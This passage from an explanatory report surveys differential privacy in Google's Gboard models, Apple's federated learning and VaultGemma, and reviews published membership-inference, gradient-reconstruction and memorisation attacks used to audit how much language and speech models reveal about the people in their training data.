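The average privacy loss is then at most ρ, and large losses are about as rare as under a bell curve with variance 2ρ. If a developer publishes two results, their values of ρ add up, which makes the total easy to compute over many rounds of training. Adding bell-curve noise once with noise multiplier z gives ρ = 1/(2z²), so doubling the noise cuts ρ to a quarter.

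A simple conversion to ε is

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ · ln(1/δ))

This is Sander and colleagues' formula with ρ in place of η². For ρ = 0.81 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰, it gives ε = 9.4. A more exact calculation gives 8.9, the value that *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (Xu and Zhang, 2024) reports for the same model. When ρ is small, ε is roughly proportional to the square root of ρ, so cutting ρ to a third lowers ε by less than half. All values of ε for Gboard below use δ = 10⁻¹⁰.

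### Better guarantees from the same population

Google lowered ε for the next-word model in Spain from 8.9 in 2022 to 5.37 in 2023 and 3.42 in 2024, without relying on more people.

Google achieved the first improvement mainly by raising the minimum time between a phone's contributions from one day to six. This increased the shortest gap from 313 rounds to 526 and limited each phone to three contributions. The gap cannot exceed the population divided by the cohort size, so the limit for Spain is about 647 rounds. For the second improvement, Google used a more efficient form of correlated noise and kept the cohort size the same.

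The privacy guarantee for US English models improved in a similar way. One model trained for 2,800 rounds, and each phone could contribute up to seven times. Its ρ was 1.31, which corresponds to an ε of about 11. Another trained for 1,360 rounds with at most two contributions per phone, and had a ρ of 0.25, which corresponds to an ε of 4.5.

### Large and small languages

McMahan, Xu and Zhang (2024), in *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice*, give figures for four languages trained with a newer type of correlated noise:

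| Language | Estimated phones | Cohort | Rounds | Most contributions from one phone | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese, Portugal | 0.83 million | 3,000 | 430 | 4 | 10.19 |
| Portuguese, Portugal | 0.83 million | 6,000 | 320 | 6 | 8.19 |
| Spanish, Spain | 4.21 million | 6,500 | 1,280 | 4 | 3.46 |
| Indonesian | 8.9 million | 6,500 | 2,350 | 5 | 3.93 |
| Portuguese, Brazil | 16.6 million | 6,500 | 2,000 | 1 | 1.25 |
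| Portuguese, Brazil | 16.6 million | 12,000 | 2,000 | 2 | 0.98 |

Brazil has 20 times as many phones as Portugal, and its best ε is about an eighth as large even though its model trained for six times as many rounds. Part of the difference comes from noise, because Google added 46% more in Brazil relative to the cohort. The same increase in Portugal would lower ρ from 0.75 to 0.35 and ε from 8.2 to 5.4, though it might reduce accuracy. Most of the rest comes from how often phones return to training. With a cohort of 6,000, Portugal runs out of new phones after 138 rounds, and in practice a phone could return after 49. In Brazil, phones waited at least 1,181 rounds before returning.

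A large population does not ensure a small ε. The Indonesian model had twice as many phones available as the model for Spain, but its guarantee was slightly weaker because it trained for almost twice as many rounds. Google had estimated that there were about 10 million phones in Mexico, yet the model it launched there to rank candidate words had an ε of 11.58.

Google can also combine users from countries that share a language. Xu and Zhang describe a next-word model trained on data from Spanish speakers in several Latin American countries. It has an ε of 0.994, and Google launched it in Colombia, Ecuador, Guatemala, Mexico and Venezuela.

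The private models seem to have lost little or no usefulness. In live tests in 2023, Google compared them with the non-private neural networks they were to replace in US English, Indian English, Brazilian Portuguese and Mexican Spanish. Users picked the private models' suggestions between 0.39% less often and 0.19% more often. But the private models had been pretrained on public web text, which saved about 1,000 rounds of training, so the tests don't isolate the effect of the noise. Google has since improved the pretraining by using imitation phone messages written by a large language model, which gave 22.8% higher next-word accuracy than web text did (Xu and Zhang, 2025, *Synthetic and federated*). Private training on users' own typing still improved the result significantly.

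Google's experience also supports estimating a large cohort's accuracy from a small one. In several languages, Xu, Zhang and colleagues compared a cohort of 500 and a noise multiplier of 0.54 with a cohort of 6,500 and a multiplier of 7. The final accuracy was similar, or slightly better with the larger cohort. In Brazil, accuracy stayed at about 14% when the cohort grew from 6,500 to 12,000 phones and the noise grew in proportion. Pelikan and colleagues' speech estimates rely on a 200-fold increase in cohort size, in a model about 40 times as large.

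### Reaching more of the phones

Many more people can use a product than contribute to its training. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference for a Japanese Gboard model. Over 38 days, 35.5 million phones were available at some point, but only 8.5 million contributed. Of the rest, 20.5 million never received a task from the server, and 6.5 million received one but never finished it.

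In Google's new system, each phone encrypts its training data and uploads it once. Protected hardware on Google's servers can decrypt the data only for programs that Google has already published, so outsiders can check the code that adds the noise. For the Japanese model, this system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used them all, which doubled the number of contributors without adding any users.

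Having all the uploads before training starts also lets Google spread out each phone's contributions evenly. An English model had 11.8 million uploads and trained for 5,000 rounds with a cohort of 6,500. Each phone contributed 2.75 times on average, so none had to take part more than three times, compared with up to eight under the old system. To reach ρ = 0.232, the old system would have needed a noise multiplier of 9.54, and the new one needed 5.16. The guarantee worsens in steps, because a phone cannot take part a fractional number of times. Beyond about 5,450 rounds, some phones would have to contribute a fourth time, and the required noise would jump.

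Daly and colleagues then tested English models on groups of 3.5 million phones. The best had a ρ of 0.215, compared with 0.641 for the model in production, with about the same typing speed. They give no ε, but at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ these values correspond to about 4.1 and 7.5. The improvement looks smaller when compared with another English model, which McMahan, Xu and Zhang had listed with a ρ of 0.29, or an ε of 4.84, though the two models may serve different groups of users.

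### Apple's cohorts

Apple has published fewer numbers. Pelikan and colleagues, most of whom work at Apple, cite earlier work with 150,000 devices per round as evidence that cohorts of that size are realistic, but they do not describe the task. Such a cohort is 23 times the size of Google's usual one, so at the same noise multiplier, the average would have a twenty-third as much noise.

One Apple task is choosing which app should handle a spoken request, such as one to play music. Ji, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues (2025), in *Private Federated Learning In Real World Application*, first simulated the training at ε = 2, with one record per device. A cohort of 10,000 devices reached 85.2% accuracy, compared with 85.6% without privacy. A cohort of 1,000 reached 83%, partly because it processed only a tenth as much data. They tried cohorts of up to 150,000, but 5,000 to 10,000 devices were enough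 for good results.

Apple then trained the model on real devices and tested it on about 15 million of them. The assistant asked users which app they meant 15.6% less often. Ji and colleagues attribute the model's improvement mainly to newer data. They do not give the cohort size or the ε for the real training run. The paper has the placeholder "ABSOLUTE NUMBER" where the number of eligible devices should appear.

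Other Apple projects collect private counts. *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024) mentions identifying iconic scenes in Apple Photos. Apple also describes a system in which devices compare artificial emails with a few of the user's own and report which is closest, much as clients do in PrE-Text. Counts like these are easier to protect than a neural network, so these projects are weak evidence about how many people a speech recogniser would need.

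### VaultGemma: a guarantee for one sequence

Google trained VaultGemma, a language model it released in 2025, from scratch with differential privacy. The model has a billion parameters, at least a hundred times as many as any of the Gboard models. *VaultGemma* reports a guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, but the privacy unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words.

The training data contains 13 trillion tokens, enough for about 12.7 billion sequences. That is more than the number of people alive, so nobody could repeat this training with one sequence per person. The δ should be well below one over the number of sequences, but it is slightly larger.

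For someone whose text fills several sequences, the group privacy rule gives these bounds:

| Sequences from one person | Approximate words | ε | δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 750 | 2 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 5 | 3,800 | 10 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10 | 7,700 | 20 | 0.008 |
| 13 | 10,000 | 26 | Above 1, so no guarantee |

A person who blogs for a year could easily write more than 10,000 words. Copies also raise the bound on privacy loss, because the training mixture can include the same document up to seven times and the guarantee covers each repeated sequence separately. A page that appears seven times could therefore have an ε of 14. The true privacy loss may be much lower than these bounds, but the VaultGemma team published no tighter figure for a whole person.

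The next table compares VaultGemma with two models trained without differential privacy, Gemma 3 1B (a recent Google model of the same size) and GPT-2 1.5B (from 2019). The first three rows come from the VaultGemma team. The last two, from *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), give an average factuality score, which measures how many of a model's claims a reference source supports.

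| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |
| Factuality, AI topics | 43.2% | 51.9% | 27.7% |
| Factuality, science topics | 39.5% | 50.4% | 39.1% |

VaultGemma is far behind Gemma 3 and roughly level with GPT-2. Privacy may not explain the whole gap to Gemma 3, because VaultGemma uses the older data and training recipe of Gemma 2. A non-private model of the same size, trained with that data and recipe, would be a fairer comparison.

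VaultGemma's final loss was within 1% of the team's prediction from smaller experiments. The team had adapted the method of the BERT scaling study, so this is good evidence that the method works for large runs. VaultGemma's average batch of 518,000 sequences was 63 times the largest batch in that study's check of the method.

### What companies choose to deploy and publish

Companies deploy private training where they already have enough users and a small model is useful, as with Gboard. When Google launched its first private model, McMahan and Thakurta wrote that it was still far from clear that the approach was possible for most models or products. A company that tries private training on a harder task and gives up has little reason to publish the attempt. Xu, Zhang and colleagues do report one failure, a German model that learned nothing in its first 1,000 rounds when the system set the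 clipping norm automatically. But they could fall back on a fixed clipping norm, and the German model they launched did well.

Google's published population sizes are estimates because the set of phones changes over time, and the VaultGemma report does not give the number of people who wrote the training text. The ε values for Gboard exclude any privacy lost in tuning the settings and choosing which version of a model to launch.

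Google's models for different languages differ in vocabulary, number of training rounds and noise as well as population, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of having more people. Google could measure that effect by training the same model on random subsets of its Japanese uploads, for example one, four and sixteen million, but none of these reports includes such a test.

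## Attacks that measure how much a model reveals about each person

Google can state a useful ε for its keyboard models because millions of phones take part. With far fewer people, ε can be enormous. For example, it was 1.1 million for Pelikan and colleagues' 34,753 speakers. But ε is only an upper bound on what the model reveals. Attacks give a lower bound, because the model reveals at least what an attack recovers.

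The limit that ε sets on an attack's success, turned around, gives a minimum value of ε. If an attack identifies a share T of the participants while wrongly accusing a share F of outsiders, then

ε ≥ ln((T − δ)/F)

An attack that correctly identifies 20% of participants while mistaking 1% of outsiders for participants proves that ε is at least 3. The true ε could be much higher, because a better attack may exist and the guarantee must also hold against attackers who know far more than real ones usually do.

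### Recognising people from texts outside the training set

In *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models*, Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues (2023) asked whether an attacker who had none of the training texts could tell that a person's writing was used to fine-tune a language model. They split the people in each dataset in half and fine-tuned the 125-million-parameter GPT-Neo model on the texts of one half. They held out a tenth of each person's texts for the attacker.

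The attacker takes m of these fresh texts from one person and compares how probable each text x is under the fine-tuned model and under the original one:

score = (1/m) · Σ ln(p_tuned(x)/p_original(x))

A high score means fine-tuning made this person's writing more predictable, so the attacker guesses that they took part. The attack needs only the probabilities from the two models.

Kandpal and colleagues measured success mainly by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that an attack scores a random participant higher than a random outsider. Guessing would get 50%, and perfect separation would get 100%. In the table, each CC-News website counts as one person, and only half of the people in each row were in the training set.

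| Dataset | People | Median texts per person | AUROC | Participants caught while wrongly accusing 1% of outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails | 136 | 279 | 88% | 4.4% |
| CC-News articles | 2,839 | 87 | 66% | 4.3% |
| Reddit comments | 5,194 | 144 | 56% | 1.5% |
| Scientific abstracts | 16,511 | 30 | 57% | 2.2% |

The Enron model had no privacy protection, so it has no finite ε. At a looser setting, the attack correctly identified 57% of the participants and misclassified 10% of outsiders as participants, which proves only that ε is at least about 1.7. Even a successful attack can therefore leave a large gap between the lower and upper bounds on ε.

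Kandpal and colleagues also showed that if the model has learned the mixture of everyone's writing perfectly, a participant's expected score is at most α · χ², where α is the person's share of the training data and χ² measures how much their writing differs from everyone else's. If everyone contributes equally, α is one divided by the number of people in training, or about 1.5% for Enron and 0.04% for Reddit. The number of people isn't the only factor, though. The abstracts come from three times as many people as the Reddit comments but are slightly easier to attack, probably because researchers keep writing about the same subjects.

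A comparison of two versions of the Reddit data, covering four and six months, comes closest to testing the effect of population alone. AUROC was 60% with 2,774 people and 56% with 5,194, and the median number of comments per person was almost the same. The two training sets contained largely different people, so some of the drop may have other causes.

To study people who are easier to recognise, the researchers copied real users to make 180 synthetic ones, then inserted the same phrase into all of each synthetic user's texts, like an email signature. On Reddit, a ten-token phrase raised AUROC from 56% to 65%. On CC-News, AUROC was 77% when each synthetic user supplied 100 articles and close to chance when each supplied 5. Limiting how much each person contributes can therefore protect a heavy contributor to a large dataset. It may do less in a small dataset, because if 68 people all supply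 fewer emails, each still supplies a sixty-eighth of the total.

Stopping training early hardly helped, because on CC-News the attack reached 95% of its final AUROC after 5% of the training. Clipping the gradient of each text, another common precaution, had no effect. A model with ten times as many parameters was no easier to attack. An attacker with only one email per person still reached an AUROC of 73% on Enron.

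### Protecting each email instead of each person

Kandpal and colleagues then trained the Enron model with example-level privacy, which hides one email at a time:

| | No privacy | ε = 32 | ε = 8 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 88.1% | 67.9% | 66.7% | 64.7% |
| Participants caught, 5% of outsiders accused | 27.9% | 10.3% | 10.3% | 11.8% |
| Participants caught, 1% of outsiders accused | 4.4% | 10.3% | 8.8% | 8.8% |
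| Loss on new emails | 2.43 | 2.67 | 2.71 | 2.77 |

For someone with 200 emails in the training set, the group privacy rule turns an ε of 32 into 6,400, which is too large to guarantee any meaningful privacy. The attack's AUROC still fell by 20 points, so differentially private training did protect people against this attack in practice.

The increase in loss at ε = 32 means about 27% higher perplexity, and private training took 24 hours instead of 1.5. Ordinary training reaches a loss below 2.67 after a third of one pass through the emails, so part of the fall in AUROC may occur because the private model learned less about everyone.

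In the row for 1% false accusations, the attacker identified more people with noise than without it, seven of the 68 participants (10.3%) compared with three (4.4%). A difference of four people may be chance, but there is no sign that the noise protected the participants whom the attacker could identify most confidently. User-level privacy, which hides all of a person's emails, would address this directly, but Kandpal and colleagues call the Enron dataset "definitely too small" for it. People in the smallest dataset were the easiest to identify and are also the hardest to protect with noise.

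### How fast the risk falls as a dataset grows

In *Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning*, Tobaben, Ito and colleagues (2024) measured how the number of training images affects membership inference, in which the attacker holds a particular image and asks whether it was in the training set. They fine-tuned image classifiers without added noise. Their attacker trains hundreds of imitation models, about half of them with the target image, and checks which half the real model resembles more. If S is the number of images per class, the attacker's advantage followed a power law:

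T − F ∝ 1/√S

A simplified classifier that stores the average of the S training images in each class shows where the square root comes from. Including the target image shifts this average by order 1/S. The attacker doesn't know the other images, and their random selection makes the average vary by order 1/√S. The shift the attacker is looking for is therefore about 1/√S times as large as this variation.

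Other records thus act as natural noise, but they protect less well than deliberate noise. Four times as many images only halve the attacker's advantage, whereas four times as many people can cut ε to a quarter in private training that adds a fixed amount of noise to the average. The natural noise also disappears if the attacker already knows the other records.

The risk to the most exposed image fell much more slowly. On microscope images of lymph nodes, it fell roughly as S^(−0.27), so halving it took about 13 times as many images. The researchers extrapolated both trends to estimate how many images would keep an attack within the limit set by ε = 1. If the attacker is willing to wrongly accuse 10% of non-members, that limit allows it to identify 27% of members. Staying within it would take 160 images per class for the average image and 7 million for the most exposed one. If the attacker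 accepts only 0.1% false accusations, the average image would require 19,000 per class.

These figures describe attacks on fine-tuned classifiers with few classes, and models trained from scratch appear to be more vulnerable. The figures also count images rather than people. A law for people would have to count patients and test the attacker on new images from those patients, as the Enron attack did with new emails.

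### What speech recognisers reveal about their speakers

*The Audio Auditor* (Miao, Xue and colleagues, 2019) gives early evidence for speech. The attacker sees only the transcripts that a recogniser produces. A classifier predicts whether the recogniser was trained on a speaker's recordings, using features such as missing letters and speaking speed. It was right 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Miao and colleagues varied the number of users used to train the classifier from 10 to 10,000, so the experiment doesn't show whether recognisers trained on more speakers leak less.

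Teixeira, Pizzi and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Membership Inference in ASR Model Auditing with Perturbed Loss Features*, attacked a speech recogniser trained on 300 hours of recordings from a part of LibriSpeech with 921 readers. With new recordings from these readers and access to the model's raw outputs, the best version of the attack had an AUROC of 85%. The different versions correctly identified 9% to 15% of members while wrongly flagging 1% of non-members.

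Those results favour the attacker, who practised on the target model. When the attacker practised on a separate model of the same design, AUROC was still up to 84%, but the share of training speakers identified at a 1% false positive rate fell to between 6% and 9%. When that model had a different design, AUROC was at most 79%. Ordinary training on a corpus of this size therefore left clear traces of the speakers, though the attack could confidently identify only a minority of them. Identifying even a minority matters in a clinical corpus, because taking part may reveal a diagnosis.

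A speech recogniser can also memorise particular recordings, but this is hard to detect because a good recogniser transcribes most clear speech correctly, whether or not it was trained on the recording. Wang, Thakkar and Mathews (2023), in *Unintended Memorization in Large ASR Models, and How to Mitigate It*, solved this problem by generating recordings of seven random words at four times normal speed. A model that was not trained on such speech gets nearly every letter wrong, so a correct transcript is evidence of memorisation.

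They inserted these test recordings into LibriSpeech between 1 and 16 times each. Then they ranked the model's accuracy on each one among 20,000 similar recordings that the model had never heard, and calculated

exposure = log₂(20,000) − log₂(rank)

A recording that the model transcribes better than all 20,000 comparison recordings has the maximum exposure of 14.3, while random ranking would give an average exposure of about 1.4. In a model with 600 million parameters, recordings that appeared 16 times in the training data almost always reached the maximum. *Efficiently Train ASR Models that Memorize Less and Perform Better*, a 2024 follow-up, found an average exposure of 4.8 for recordings that appeared once, equivalent to ranking in the top 4%.

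Clipping each recording's gradient, without adding noise, lowered exposure to about 1 even for recordings that appeared 16 times. In Wang and colleagues' larger model, this raised the word error rate only from 4.00% to 4.09%, but training took about twice as long. Clipping the average gradient of the few recordings on each processor kept the original training speed and gave a slightly better word error rate of 3.87%, but protected frequently repeated recordings less well.

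So a training method with no finite ε can remove all the memorisation that a good test detects. But this test measures whether the model remembers odd recordings in synthetic voices, not whether it has become better at one real person's voice. In Kandpal and colleagues' experiments, clipping gave no protection against an attack that looks for that kind of improvement.

Attacks can also recover words from a model's training data. In *Extracting Targeted Training Data from ASR Models, and How to Mitigate It*, Amid, Thakkar and Beaufays (2022) recovered names from the LibriSpeech training data with a fill-in-the-blank method called noise masking. According to Wang and colleagues, this kind of extraction has worked only for common, structured parts of the training data.

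### Updates from a single speaker

In federated learning, an attacker who sees a phone's update before the server averages it is looking at the effect of one person's data, so adding more people to the training set does not hide that person's contribution.

Dang, Thakkar and colleagues (2021), in *A Method to Reveal Speaker Identity in Distributed ASR Training*, reconstructed the sound features of a single recording from its gradient and compared them with the voices of 2,484 LibriSpeech speakers. The best match was the right speaker 34% of the time, compared with 0.04% for guessing. They assumed that the attacker knows the transcript and the length of the recording, and they used recordings of at most four seconds. Dropout, a common training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network, reduced the attack's success rate to zero.

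Later reconstructions were more faithful. In *Speech Privacy Leakage from Shared Gradients in Distributed Learning* (2023), a speaker-verification test matched speech rebuilt from gradients to the original recording 90% of the time. That result depends on which sound features the recogniser uses, and another common kind revealed very little about the speaker.

An attacker may be able to link a model to a speaker without reconstructing any speech. Tomashenko, Mdhaffar and colleagues (2021), in *Privacy Attacks for Automatic Speech Recognition Acoustic Models*, adapted a recogniser to individual speakers with about four minutes of speech each. They then ran the adapted models on unrelated recordings and compared how adaptation had changed their internal signals. From this they could tell whether two models belonged to the same speaker, with false-match and missed-match rates of about 1% each.

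These attacks provide little evidence about how much a finished model reveals when it averages thousands of speakers. But they show that a large population protects people only if nobody can inspect each person's updates separately or if each phone adds its own noise. Adding noise on each phone requires far more people for the same accuracy.

### How many repetitions before a secret comes out

A phone number may appear in many of one person's messages. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) tested how much this repetition affects what a model reveals. They fine-tuned four models of one to two billion parameters on about 83,000 examples, including 800 secret email addresses and phone numbers that each appeared between 1 and 50 times. The attacker gave the model the text that came before a secret and checked whether the model produced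 the secret.

Without privacy protection, LLaMA-3.2-1B revealed 16% of the secrets that appeared 5 times in its training data, 64% of those that appeared 10 times and 95% of those that appeared 20 times. Gemma-3-1B revealed almost none of the secrets that appeared 10 times, 8% of those that appeared 20 times and 62% of those that appeared 50 times. To check that repetition was the cause, the researchers trained Gemma-2-2B on the same 50 secrets at different frequencies. It revealed none of them when they appeared once, 36% when they appeared 5 times and 90% when they appeared 10 times.

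Clipping alone did not reliably reduce leakage. It cut LLaMA's leakage at 20 repetitions from 95% to 39%, but at 50 repetitions LLaMA leaked every secret even with clipping. Gemma-3 leaked more with clipping than without it at 50 repetitions.

When the models were trained with enough noise for ε = 5 per example, the attack recovered no secrets from any of them in 9,600 attempts. By the group privacy rule, a secret that appears 50 times has an ε of 250 and no useful δ, so this result doesn't follow from the formal guarantee alone. The models also became worse at their ordinary tasks. On a reasoning test with three possible answers, LLaMA's accuracy fell from 79% to 47%, and VaultGemma's fell from 54% to 32%, no better than guessing. Gemma-2 lost less accuracy, falling from 87% to 74%, and the attack still recovered none of its secrets.

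### Typical people and exposed people

These results may mean that weak formal guarantees often protect people well in practice. The evidence is strongest for preventing the recovery of exact words, where modest example-level noise stopped every attempt. It is weaker for hiding whether someone took part. With example-level noise, the Enron attack still had an AUROC of 65% to 68%, and the model became considerably less accurate.

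The competing interpretation is that average scores hide the people most at risk. The lymph-node images support this, since the most exposed image needs a dataset tens of thousands of times as large as the average image does. The synthetic users also support it, since one repeated phrase made them easier to find. Noor and colleagues found a related problem with the scores themselves. In several models, one membership score separated training examples from new ones with an AUROC above 96%, but its AUROC was 54% when they used it to predict which secrets an attacker could extract. A developer who checked only the examples with the highest scores would have missed many of the extracted secrets.

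Both readings can be true of the same model, and population size affects how much they differ. The attack could barely detect the typical person among thousands of Reddit users, so the main concern there is unusual people. But it worked on typical participants in groups of 68 Enron employees and several hundred audiobook readers. The reassuring reading therefore has the least support for small groups, where developers would most like to rely on it.

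### Auditing a corpus of 80 people

Suppose a clinic trains a speech model on 80 patients, then tests an attack on them and on 80 similar people who didn't take part. If the attack identifies all the patients and flags nobody else, the clinic knows that the model exposes its patients. But with so few people, even this perfect result shows only that ε is at least about 3.3, using 95% confidence for each of the attack's true and false positive rates, so the audit can't distinguish a moderate ε from one in the millions.

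Even if the attack catches none of the 80 patients, its true success rate among similar patients could still be as high as 3.7%, or about three people in a group of that size. This estimate applies only to the attack that the clinic tried.

The usual audit designs also take contributors away from training. Kandpal and colleagues kept half of the people out of training to serve as outsiders. If the clinic did the same, it could train on only 40 patients. Adding their 180 synthetic users would more than triple the number of contributors, so the audited model would reveal less about each patient than the real one. The clinic could recruit outsiders elsewhere, but they would have to match the patients in age, illness and recording equipment. Otherwise the attack might separate the groups by those differences, even if the model had memorized no one.

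Training on a small corpus takes little compute, so the clinic could train hundreds of models on different random subsets of its patients and test how much each patient's presence changes the result, much as Tobaben and colleagues did for single images with 257 models. This would show which patients a given attack identifies most easily, including those whom an average would hide, but it wouldn't limit what a better attack could find.
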